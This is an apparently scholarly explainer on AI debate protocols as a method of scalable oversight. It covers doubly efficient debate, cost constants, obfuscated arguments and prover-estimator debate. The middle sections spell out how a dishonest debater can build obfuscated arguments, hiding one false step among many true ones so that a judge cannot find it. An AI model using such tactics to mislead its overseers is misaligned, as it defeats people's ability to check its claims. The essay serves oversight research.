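In a *doubly efficient* protocol, the honest strategies *A* and *B* must run in polynomial time, while the dishonest strategies *A*′ and *B*′ have no time limit. The judge's time may grow at most linearly with the length of the question and of whatever the judge shows to a person. The number of times the judge consults people must grow more slowly than the length of the question, and ideally stay constant.

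The limit on the honest debater's computation excludes protocols that are impossible to run in practice. For example, no language model could play an honest Alice who can win only by trying every possible solution. As in the 2018 model, the judge is protected from a false "yes" only when Bob plays well, but here he can play well enough in polynomial time.

Both the debaters and the judge can consult the oracle that stands for human judgement. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' interpretation, the judge does this by asking an actual person, while a debater predicts what a person would say, using what it learned in training, and may lie about the prediction. The debaters can therefore make millions of predictions without adding to the human work.

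During training, two models play this game against each other, and people answer the judge's questions. Once the models are in use, they still debate, but people no longer answer the judge's questions. The user trusts Alice's answer as long as Bob doesn't object. Irving and colleagues had hoped that users could take the opening answer without running a debate. Running the debate takes more computation, but it lets a second model object to each new answer.

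### What the four theorems cost

Suppose people could settle a question by following a written procedure of *T* steps, some of which require a person's judgement. The procedure uses *S* bits of memory, and each question to a person is at most *l* bits long. *K* measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small shifts in people's opinions. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Theorem | What it covers | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
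|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Procedures with limited memory | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | Fixed number |
| 5.3 | Any such procedure, with cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | Fixed number |
| 6.2 | Judgements that vary from person to person | *K*² *T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |
| 7.1 | Solutions that the debater proposes itself | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | Fixed number |

(The statement of Theorem 7.1 gives the honest debater's time as *T*, but its proof reuses the protocol of Theorem 5.3, which takes *T* log *T*.)

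Theorem 5.1 uses the halving debate and counts the work each debater does. An honest Alice runs the procedure once and reads the midpoints off her record. An honest Bob reruns only the stretch in dispute, which halves each time, so his total work is also proportional to *T*. For a procedure of about a million steps that uses 100,000 bits of memory, the judge reads about 20 midpoint states, or two million bits, and asks a person at most one question. The protocol of Reingold and colleagues, which has a single prover, takes time that grows with *S*² instead of *S*, and nobody knows whether *S*² is necessary. Their protocol also relies on the PCP theorem, so it fails when the procedure depends on human judgement.

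A procedure that uses a lot of memory can still give the judge a lot to read. One that reviews a contract, for example, may need to keep the whole contract in memory, so every midpoint state the judge reads is at least as long as the contract. Theorem 5.3 removes this burden, Theorem 6.2 allows for disagreement between people, and Theorem 7.1 covers questions that come without a procedure for answering them.

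### One transcript and one disputed step

The protocol for Theorem 5.3 applies the gate-by-gate debate about a circuit to a whole procedure. Alice writes out the transcript, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the step is a matter of judgement, the judge asks a person.

When spot-checking a single prover, the lawyer had to read nearly all of the contract's 10,000 clauses. In debate, Bob names the bad clause, and the lawyer reads only that one.

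The honest side does only a modest amount of work because the procedure has only one correct transcript. Bob produces it himself and points to the first entry where Alice's transcript differs. Even with unlimited computing power, Alice can't reach a false conclusion without including a false step, though she can choose where to put it.

Nobody questions copies of the debaters in this protocol, but the next one depends on them.

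### When people disagree

The theorems so far assume that each question has one human answer, but for many questions the answer depends on whom the judge asks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat a judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person. If three quarters of people would say "yes", the oracle returns "yes" with probability 75%. Two honest runs of the procedure can then produce different transcripts, so Bob can't find a lie just by comparing transcripts.

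The paper's example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students and plans a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. The researcher will search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks. The researcher will then combine the results with a standard statistical model and look for reasons why the studies differ. Most of this is mechanical, but people may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw.

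Alice carries out the plan, and Bob follows her work. At each step they do the following:

1. Alice states the probability that the next entry is "yes", given the entries so far. For one study, she says that 75% of people would see a clear flaw.
2. Alice and Bob each ask a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. For example, 0.62 and 0.85 add up to 1.47, which becomes 0.47.
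3. The entry is "yes" if the result is no greater than Alice's probability. Since 0.47 is below 0.75, the entry says that the study is flawed, and Alice leaves it out.
4. Bob lets the debate continue or stops it. He should stop it if his own estimate of the probability is too far from Alice's.
5. If Bob stops the debate, the judge puts the question to a sample of human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

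If Bob never stops the debate, the final entry determines the outcome. If he stops it at a mechanical step, such as an addition, the judge checks that step directly.

The joint random number keeps Alice from choosing the results she wants. Without it, she could truthfully say 75% for every doubtful study and then discard only those in which caffeine made no difference, and Bob would have no false probability to challenge. If one of the two numbers is random and the other is chosen without seeing it, every value of the combined number is equally likely, so neither debater can control it alone.

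Bob can stop the debate only once, so human raters consider at most one question per debate. He risks losing if he stops it at an accurate probability, because the raters will probably confirm it. Alice has to state every probability accurately, since she can't tell where Bob will stop.

The protocol guarantees that Alice wins at least 60% of the time if the answer is "yes" and she is honest, and at most 40% if the answer is "no" and Bob is honest. These margins are narrow partly because the procedure itself may be right only two thirds of the time. Taking the majority verdict of about 130 independent debates reduces the chance of a wrong verdict to about 1%, though each debate may need its own human sample.

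### How sensitive the conclusion may be

Alice and Bob only estimate what people would say, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors at every step. Such errors can add up over a long procedure. Theorem 6.2 therefore applies only to procedures whose conclusion doesn't depend too strongly on them. A procedure *M* is *K-Lipschitz* at the real oracle *O* if, for every other oracle *O*′,

$$\sup_x\big|\Pr[M^{O}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{O'}(x)=1]\big| \;<\; K\,\sup_z\big|\Pr[O(z)=1]-\Pr[O'(z)=1]\big|.$$

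The right-hand side uses the largest difference between the two oracles on any judgement *z*, and the left-hand side uses the largest change in the procedure's conclusion on any question *x*. If *K* = 5 and people's opinions on each judgement shift by at most one percentage point, the chance of a "yes" conclusion changes by less than five points on any question.

An average has a small *K*. Suppose the procedure picks one of 1,000 customer letters at random and asks a rater whether it is courteous. If the share of raters who say "yes" shifts by at most one percentage point for each letter, the overall chance of a "yes" also shifts by at most one percentage point, so *K* is about 1. But a simple poll could check an average without a debate. The theorem is more useful when the judgements depend on one another but small shifts in them don't change the conclusion much.

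*K* is large for a chain in which every step must hold. Suppose a conclusion stands only if 1,000 raters, each answering a different question, all say "yes". If 99.99% of people would say "yes" to each question, the conclusion stands about 90% of the time. If 99.9% would, it stands only about 37% of the time. A drop of 0.09 percentage points on each question lowers the conclusion's chance of standing by 54 points, so *K* is at least about 600. The judge's work grows with *K*², which is already more than 350,000 here, while asking all the questions directly takes 1,000 judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a related example, asking whether an odd number of people said "yes", where one changed answer reverses the result.

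*K* is never more than roughly *T*, and the theorem saves human work only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*. Whether a majority vote meets this condition depends on how evenly opinion is split. If the split is almost even, a majority of *n* votes has a *K* of about 0.8√*n*, so *K*² grows as fast as *n* and the saving disappears. If 70% of people agree, *K* is about 5 however many people vote.

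This matters for contracts, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use as their opening example, noting that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. A contract in which any clause can do that much damage is a chain. Under Theorem 5.3, one judgement is enough for such a contract if lawyers never disagree, but if they do, asking one lawyer about each clause gives a *K* close to the number of clauses.

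Majority votes can help here. Suppose 101 lawyers vote on each of 10,000 clauses, and about 90% of lawyers would approve any good clause and reject any bad one. Opinion would have to shift by more than 20 points before the majorities began to fail, which brings *K* down to about 4. Majority votes helped much less in spot-checking a single prover, because the prover could put all its false entries on one clause, which Bob would point to in a debate.

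### How large the constant is

"Constant" means only that the number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*. The paper states the number for the stochastic protocol. It sets *d* to 150*K*, rounded up, and the judge takes

$$r = 192\,d^2 \log 100$$

samples. For *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and 192 × 150² is 4,320,000. The proof needs a natural logarithm, since it bounds the chance of a misleading sample by 2*e*<sup>−*r*/(192*d*²)</sup> and wants this to be 1 in 50. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the judge needs about 20 million human judgements to settle one disputed step. For *K* = 10 it needs about two billion.

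The sample is this large because the test is strict. The judge rejects Alice's probability if it differs from the raters' share by 1/(4*d*) or more, which is one sixth of a percentage point for *K* = 1. If she says that 75% of people would see a flaw in the caffeine study, she wins only if the share in the sample is between about 74.83% and 75.17%. By comparison, an opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

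The alternative is to follow the procedure directly, putting each question to one rater. This takes at most *T* human judgements and gives the right answer at least two thirds of the time, which is a better guarantee than the debate's. With these constants, the debate saves human work only if the procedure requires more than about 20 million judgements. A caffeine review with fifty doubtful studies requires fifty, so it shows how the protocol works but not how it saves work. For the contract with 101 lawyers per clause, direct review takes about a million judgements, while a debate with *K* = 4 could take more than 300 million.

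The paper doesn't optimise its constants, so these figures can be improved. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound on sampling error, reduces the 20 million samples to about 3.3 million without changing the protocol. If *d* were 20 instead of 150, the same proof would still give an honest Alice at least a 59% chance of winning when she is right, and a dishonest one at most 44% when she is wrong. The judge would then need about 59,000 samples, which is still a lot of people to consult about one study, and the weaker guarantee would require more repetitions.

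### The version in Lean

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved Theorem 6.2 in Lean, mainly to learn the language. They say that the constants in the Lean proof differ from those in the paper and that readers in doubt should trust the Lean ones.

The Lean statement also differs from the one in the paper. Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the code's entry in an index of Lean packages, explains that the proof covers the protocol's correctness but not its memory use, and counts only questions to the oracle as time. The formalization defines the Lipschitz condition a little differently, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. The code also replaces the two random numbers from the debaters' copies with a trusted coin toss, so the machine-checked proof doesn't show that Alice and Bob can produce a fair toss themselves, though the argument for that is short.

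In a Lean forum post, *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) calls the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step". He expects later results to need several oracles, some representing methods that only machines have.

### When the debater proposes the plan

In the caffeine example, the researcher supplies the plan. Theorem 7.1 and its stochastic counterpart, Theorem 7.2, cover the case where the researcher only asks whether caffeine improves learning. Alice then has to produce a plan, justify each part of it and carry it out. The plan and its justification serve as a witness. The procedure under debate now checks that every part of the plan is clearly correct and then follows the plan, so Bob can attack either the plan or its execution.

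The resource requirements stay the same because the theorems treat the witness as given. They don't count the time Alice spends finding a good plan, which may be the hardest part. An honest Bob can defeat any plan she proposes if no good one exists, but she also loses if a good plan exists and she can't find it, even though the correct answer is then "yes".

### What has to be true of the debaters and the judges

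All of these theorems require a transcript that people could check in full if they had enough time. The judge sees only one step, but people must be able to assess every step. This is plausible for a meta-analysis or a contract review, but less so for a system that recognises a disease in a scan through millions of numerical operations, none of which means anything to a doctor. The operations may take only polynomial time, and a computer could confirm each one, but that would certify only that the system ran as designed, not that the patient has the disease.

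Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this requirement a key limitation and ask whether another model could give the honest side an efficient strategy without such a transcript. A later paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), addresses this question.

The debaters also have to predict human judgement very accurately. In the proof for *K* = 1, an honest Alice estimates every probability to within 1/(8*d*), or about 0.08 percentage points. If she says 74% when the true share is 75%, a dishonest Bob who notices can stop the debate there, and the raters will almost certainly prove her wrong. An honest debater can therefore lose because of a single one-point error in a thousand steps. In the formal model she avoids such errors by consulting the oracle as often as she needs, but a real model has only what it learned in training. Brown-Cohen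 and colleagues acknowledge that they may be assuming the debaters are too powerful, and leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

Finally, the theorems treat human judgement as the standard of truth. Suppose three quarters of raters mistake a small sample for a clear methodological flaw. Alice wins by saying that 75% of raters would find a flaw, and loses if she correctly insists that the study is sound. "Honest" means following the procedure and predicting people's verdicts accurately, whether or not those verdicts are right.

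The stochastic protocol handles variation between raters, but not mistakes that most of them share. UK AISI describes systematic human error as a weak point for debate. It also separates the debate protocol, which lets the judge skip most of the steps, from the procedure *M*, which determines when people give their judgement and whether they hear counterarguments first. Even a good protocol can't fix flaws in *M*. If *M* has tired raters assess a study in thirty seconds, the debate will accurately predict their rushed judgements.

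A probability of 50% for a study can also mean either that half of people are sure it has a flaw and half are sure it doesn't, or that everyone is guessing. More information might settle the question if everyone is guessing, but the protocol treats both cases alike. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest separating these kinds of uncertainty in future work. They also ask whether debate could still work if the oracle gave wrong answers to a limited set of questions.

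### Which objections the result answers

In slides for the 2024 conference, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list four weaknesses of the theory behind Irving and colleagues' proposal: human judgement is noisy, it is expensive, debaters have limited computing power, and refuting a lie may be harder than telling one. Their theorems address all four, but some better than others.

The answer on computing power is the strongest, because the honest side needs only about as much time as the procedure itself, with the extra factor of *K*² if people disagree.

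This also partly answers the objection from Chen and colleagues that debate needs two evenly matched models. An honest debater can win against an opponent with far more computing power, but it must still be capable enough to follow the whole procedure and predict people's verdicts. A weak model can't do that however much time it has.

Chen and colleagues also object that debate assumes one of the models is truthful. The theorems guarantee that whichever debater has the correct side has a strategy that wins more often than not, and enough compute to carry it out. They don't guarantee that a trained model will tell the truth. If training finds that strategy, or another that wins as often, the judge will usually reach the right verdict. Otherwise, Bob may overlook a false step in a transcript, and the judge will never check it.

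Irving and colleagues left open the empirical question of whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Under the new definition, it is a theorem that lying is harder, but only for lies within a transcript that the honest side can recompute step by step. The theorem handles noise only for procedures with a small *K*. It also shows that the human effort required need not grow with the length of the procedure, but the constants in the proof are too large for any review that people would carry out today.

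## Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

Doubly efficient debate works only if Alice can write out every step of her argument. The halving debate about primes avoided this limit because Alice unpacked only the part of her claim that Bob disputed. But it assumed that Bob knew which part was false, and a debater can be certain that an argument contains a mistake without knowing where it is. A dishonest opponent can cause this with an *obfuscated argument*, a false argument split into steps so that neither side can feasibly find the flaw, even if both know it exists.

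### Knowing that a number has factors without knowing them

Fast tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. If *N* is an odd prime, dividing 2<sup>*N*−1</sup> by *N* leaves a remainder of 1. For 15, the power is 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. This shows that 15 is composite without using its factors, 3 and 5. The Miller-Rabin test, a refinement of this idea, works quickly even on numbers with hundreds of digits.

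Suppose *N* is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each, and Alice claims that *N* is prime. She divides the range from 2 to the square root of *N* into ten intervals, each about equally likely to contain the smaller prime, and says of each one that it contains no factor. Bob has run the Miller-Rabin test, so he knows that *N* is composite and that one of her ten statements is false. If he could reliably tell which one, he could repeat the process on smaller and smaller intervals until he found the factor, but nobody knows a feasible way to factor such a number.

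If Bob guesses, he has a one in ten chance of picking the right interval. Alice then splits that interval into ten smaller ones, and after three rounds the chance that all his guesses were right is one in a thousand. Alice can do this without knowing the factors, so she needs no more computing power than Bob has.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes the same trick with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. In this version, the honest debater also argues that a primality test reports the number is composite, that a certain lemma is true, and that the lemma implies the test is reliable. The liar can reply that one of these steps must be wrong but that it is hard to say which. The judge has two long arguments and the same objection to both. Random checks rarely help the judge tell them apart, because the honest argument has no error to find and the checks almost never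 find one in the dishonest argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat a debate. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that mistakes in a proof about a primality test are easy to find, whereas factors are hard to find. An objector who can't point to a mistake in the proof is then probably wrong. Barnes and Christiano worry more about arguments that show no such difference.

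### A recipe for obfuscation

Simple logic is enough to hide a false statement among many true ones. Let *A* be the statement that the smaller prime factor of *N* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Anyone who can't factor *N* can only guess whether it is true. To argue that 2 + 2 = 5, Alice makes two claims:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then 2 + 2 = 5.

In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, the second if *A* is true and the first if *A* is false. Bob has a 50% chance of guessing which one.

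To defend *A*, Alice picks a statement *B* whose truth is unknown and makes two claims, "if *B*, then *A*" and "if *B* implies *A*, then *A*". When *A* is true, both claims are true. When *A* is false, exactly one is false, the first if *B* is true and the second if *B* is false. She can split each of these claims in the same way with a new unknown statement, which gives four claims, still with only one false when *A* is false. After ten rounds of splitting, a false *A* produces 1,024 claims, of which 1,023 are true.

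According to Barnes and Christiano, the debater in ordinary subjects picks a subclaim that is very likely if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The subclaim should also sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should help the case if it is false but the judge accepts it. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending a true statement or has gathered enough false assumptions to support the answer.

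### Obfuscation in debates between people

The problem came up in the physics debates that Barnes and Christiano helped run at OpenAI. Splitting claims and cross-examining debaters had dealt with evasion and ambiguity, but dishonest debaters could still win with obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano report that they seemed able to construct one for every physics question they were studying. Their examples concern an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In each case, the early splits don't reveal which half contains the mistake, and the only apparent way to find it is to read every statement.

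The honest arguments were long too. Two of them had about 30 statements each when less than half of the argument had been written out. At the points where the debaters finally disagreed, the largest difference was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to expect.

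This evidence comes from a few puzzles, and most of the people who had trouble locating the flaws were working on the project. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried, the answer was "Not systematically."

An obfuscated argument usually differs from the reasoning that led the debater to the answer, but an honest argument can too, so the difference doesn't reveal the obfuscation. A physicist may rely on a sense of which approach to a problem will stay simple, then have to build a completely different argument for a judge who lacks that experience. Experts can be justifiably 90% sure of many things without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

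Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust two kinds of argument: those small enough that a random search would find a single flaw, and those robust enough to be right unless they contain many flaws. In complexity terms, debaters limited to polynomial time can certify only *MA*, the claims for which Merlin can send a written proof that Arthur checks using coin tosses. Debaters with unlimited computing power can reach PSPACE, which is far above MA.

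### A second oracle for what the debaters know

Debaters could avoid the problem by writing everything out, as in doubly efficient debate, but an AI system may know things that would take too long to spell out. Brown-Cohen and Irving model this in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) by adding a second oracle to the one that represents human judgement. The second oracle represents whatever the debaters have learned to answer in a single step. Both can reply "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The debaters' oracle can answer everything the human one can, and more. Every question to it can be broken down into a longer series of steps that people can judge.

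Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and a person needs 1,000 smaller steps to follow each of them. The full human version has a million steps. It is tempting to write out only two short transcripts:

1. Alice writes the 1,000 steps in her own terms.
2. Bob names one that he says is wrong.
3. Alice expands that step into 1,000 steps that a person can judge.
4. Bob names one of those, and the judge checks it.

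This takes 2,000 steps instead of a million, and more levels would reduce the number further. But the debaters' oracle may reply "I don't know" to every question in the first transcript. Alice can then fill in definite answers, exactly one of them wrong, without knowing which. Bob has no way to choose a step, so he has to check all 1,000 expansions, which again takes about a million steps.

One possible remedy is for Bob to test whether Alice can answer such questions. In the factoring debate, he can pick two primes, multiply them and ask a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor of the product. He knows the answer because he chose the primes, just as the verifier in the graph protocol knew which graph it had renumbered. If the copy claims to know and answers wrongly, the debate can continue on Bob's number, where he can find every false step.

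For this to work, Bob must be able to make questions with known answers, and Alice must be unable to tell them from the real ones. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses cryptographic hash functions as an example where Bob can't make such questions. Nobody can feasibly find an input to such a function that gives a prescribed output, so if the question is whether some input gives a particular fixed output, Bob can't produce a solved example. But if the output may vary from question to question, he can choose an input, compute its output and ask whether some input gives that output. Brown-Cohen and Irving did not find a general condition that separates these two cases. Alice could also admit that she doesn't know about Bob's number and still claim to know about hers, and it is unclear how to prove that the two questions are equally hard.

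### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

In June 2025, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* introduced a protocol in which Bob never has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make Alice the prover, who splits claims, and Bob the estimator, who says how likely each part is to be true. It proceeds as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw with Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
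2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and a rule fixed in advance turns it into a verdict on the claim. The gap between that verdict and Bob's earlier estimate goes to Alice as points if she named the right direction, and to Bob if she named the wrong one.
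5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the debate continues with it.
6. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

The points at stake grow from round to round, and whatever one debater gains the other loses.

In the factoring debate, Bob knows that *N* is composite, so he gives Alice's claim that it is prime a probability of 0%. When she divides the claim into ten statements, each denying that *N* has a factor in a particular interval, he says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each statement therefore has a probability of 90%, which is consistent with his first estimate because *N* has a factor in every combination he allows. If he could give only separate probabilities, ten independent chances of 90% would imply a 35% probability that *N* is prime, and Alice could collect points for the contradiction.

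Alice now has to pick an interval and say in which direction Bob is wrong. Suppose she says that 90% is too low and, for simplicity, that the truth comes out at once. Nine times in ten she is right and gains 0.1. Once in ten she is wrong and loses 0.9. On average she gets

$$0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0.$$

Saying "too high" also gains her nothing on average, because she doesn't know where the factor is either and so can't exploit Bob's ignorance.

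A rule for scoring debaters' probabilities has to account for the size of an error, because rewarding whichever guess was closer would favour overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that is true with 98% probability. If an honest debater says 98% and a liar says 99.99%, the liar's number is closer to the outcome 98% of the time.

### Why a true argument has to be stable

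An honest Alice also needs a way to win when Bob is lying. Suppose she knows that every step of a 1,000-step argument holds, and correctly claims that the argument is valid. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He is completely wrong about whether the argument is valid, but he gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true, and the only error Alice can catch is that this estimate is too low by a thousandth.

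An honest Bob would say the same thing about an obfuscated argument with one false step in 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues resolve the ambiguity against Alice in both cases, so an honest Alice has to find an argument that small errors can't overturn.

*Stability* measures this. Let *z* be the true answers to the subclaims, let *z*′ be random answers, and let *M* be the rule that combines answers into a verdict. The argument is *ρ-stable* at this point if, for every ε > 0 and every way of choosing *z*′ such that each answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

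$$\Pr[M(z')\ne M(z)]\le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

The errors may be related in any way. Suppose a drug is judged to work if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. Overturning the majority requires reversing one sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. The most efficient method is to pick that quarter at random. Each supporting study is then wrong with probability 1/4, while the verdict is always wrong, so ρ = 4.

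A chain of *q* steps that must all hold has ρ = *q*. If one randomly chosen step is false, each step is wrong with probability 1/*q* but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is at least *q*. It is also at most *q*, because the probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, which is *q*ε.

The reward rule uses the same number, ρ, as the factor by which the stakes grow in each round. If ρ is 4 and Bob gives a true claim a probability of only 20%, he is off by 0.8. To remain consistent, he must then be wrong about at least one subclaim by 0.8/4 = 0.2. Alice picks that subclaim, and because the stakes are now four times as high, the smaller error carries the same penalty as the original would have. Bob can keep spreading his error more thinly without reducing the penalty. Over the whole debate, he loses four times what the lie saved him at the start.

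### The theorem and its correction

Let the debate have *d* levels of splitting. If Alice can answer every subclaim she raises and her argument is ρ-stable throughout, the theorem guarantees her an average payoff of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> on that question, whatever Bob does. Conversely, for every strategy Alice might adopt, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff over all questions to

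$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256. If she gives the right answer only half the time, Bob can hold her to about 1/512.

The second guarantee, that false claims lose, holds even if Alice's argument is unstable and nobody can settle its subclaims. But Alice can win with a true claim only if a stable argument for it exists and she can find it. Without such an argument, she may know the right answer and be unable to show it.

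When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, they described a stable argument as one where a probability of 90% for each subclaim should give perhaps 95% for the main claim, so uncertainty shrinks from the subclaims to the main claim. A revision dated 23 July 2026 redefined stability to correct an error in the main theorem. The new definition lets errors grow by a factor of up to ρ at each level, and the rewards are set to compensate.

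Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but this holds only for small splits. The bound on the size of his strategy is proportional to

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2},$$

where *n* is the length of the question. Bob has to handle all 2<sup>*q*</sup> combinations of answers, so the factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup> is 512 for three subclaims, about a billion for ten and hopeless for 99. The margin η also has to be smaller than the payoff it is meant to protect. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the factor 1/η² is therefore already above 65,000.

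The proof also doesn't supply a way to find Bob's strategy. It starts with a Bob who treats all combinations as equally likely and corrects him whenever Alice could use her strategy to tell his estimates from the truth. Only a limited number of corrections are possible, so a reasonably small strategy must exist. But each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has, so ordinary training would have to find the strategy some other way. Bob's strategy can also run copies of Alice as part of its calculation, so the theorem doesn't cover a Bob who lacks access to what Alice knows.

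Beth Barnes, commenting on the announcement, praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of the original problem. A judge could always have avoided false conclusions by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and she doubted that the protocol does this for the examples she and Christiano had given. The theorem supports her on long chains, since their ρ grows with their length. But the protocol does improve on blanket rejection for stable arguments, which can win even though nobody checks them in full.

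Training may not produce the predicted behaviour. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe the first end-to-end test of the protocol with language models, using long-context reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They present it as a study of misaligned incentives, although they took care to match the rewards to the theory.

### Letting Bob object or sample

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Bob no longer estimates anything:

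1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her answers must imply her claim under the agreed rule.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that he calculates from the rule, and the debate continues with it.
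4. After *d* levels, the judge checks the remaining subclaim.

Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 answers are wrong. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a wrong one. Li and colleagues round this to one in four, the exact limit as the number of papers grows.

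If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single wrong answer among those 50 would reverse the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding it, since a random pick succeeds only one time in 50. With a limit of 4, he can point out that her claim is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

She loses this way even if exactly 50 papers support the claim. Answering "no" when the true number is 49 doesn't work either, because one of the other 50 papers could change the answer. This rule can't certify either answer when the evidence is that close.

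The measure behind Bob's calculation is *fractional block sensitivity*, which Li and colleagues take from the study of how many questions an algorithm must ask. Bob gives each answer *i* a weight *t<sub>i</sub>* of zero or more. Any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that satisfies this:

$$\rho=\min\sum_i t_i\quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every such set } B.$$

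Bob then picks each answer with probability *t<sub>i</sub>*/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form one of these sets, so he picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. For the 66 papers, a weight of 1/17 each works, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. This number equals the stability measure of prover-estimator debate when both use the same answers. But Li and colleagues calculate it from Alice's stated answers, which Bob can see, while the earlier protocol requires stability at the true answers, which he may not know.

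The weights needn't be equal. Suppose the claim also requires one large trial to be sound. The trial gets a weight of 1 because a flaw in it alone could overturn the conclusion, and the total weight rises to about 4.9. Bob picks the trial about 20% of the time and each supporting paper about 1.2% of the time. If he picked among all 67 equally, he would check the trial only 1.5% of the time. Equal weights are enough in the special case of the ε-robust computations used to spot-check a single prover.

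### What ten levels cost

Bob keeps a false claim under discussion with probability at least 1/ρ at each of the *d* levels, so he catches a lie with probability at least ρ<sup>−*d*</sup> in one debate. He therefore needs on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> debates to have a good chance of catching it.

With 99 subclaims at each of ten levels, the complete argument has 99<sup>10</sup> final statements, or about 9 × 10<sup>19</sup>. If ρ is 4 at every level, the product over the ten levels is 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, and Bob needs about 4.8 million debates to catch a lie with 99% probability. Those debates would reach only a tiny fraction of the final statements, but each one ends with a human judgement. An AI system that could predict those judgements might do the search itself and show a person only a suspicious statement.

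| Argument at each level | ρ | ρ<sup>3</sup> | ρ<sup>10</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of 99 papers in favour | about 4 | 64 | about 1 million |
| 50 of 99 papers in favour | 50 | 125,000 | about 10<sup>17</sup> |
| 99 steps that must all hold | 99 | 970,299 | about 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

In the last row, random sampling takes as many debates as there are statements, so it gains nothing over checking them all. Splitting the chain into smaller pieces doesn't help. Alice can divide 1,024 steps into two halves, then divide a half into two quarters, and so on. Each split has ρ = 2, well below the limit of 4, but reaching a single step takes ten levels, and 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, the original number of steps.

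The same calculation applies to an obfuscated factoring argument. If Alice uses ten intervals, ρ is 10 and Bob can object immediately. If she uses two, she passes the test, but after ten levels the interval still contains far too many numbers for the judge to check, so the limit on depth matters as much as the limit on sensitivity.

### Comparing the two guarantees

Prover-estimator debate gives Bob a good strategy only after Alice has chosen hers. This makes it a *Stackelberg* game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. Li and colleagues, by contrast, prove that following their protocol honestly is a *dominant* strategy for both debaters, provided the protocol is repeated enough times for Bob to catch a lie. A dominant strategy works at least as well as any alternative, whatever the opponent does.

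| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the next subclaim | Alice | Bob, at random |
| What Bob needs | Estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth | The rule and its sensitivity |
| False claims lose | On average over questions | On every question, with enough repetitions |
| Solution | Stackelberg equilibrium, Alice commits first | Dominant strategies |
| Size of the effect | Payoffs of order 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> | Detection probability of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup> |

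If Alice lies only on very rare questions, her average payoff barely changes, but Li and colleagues' guarantee covers those questions as well.

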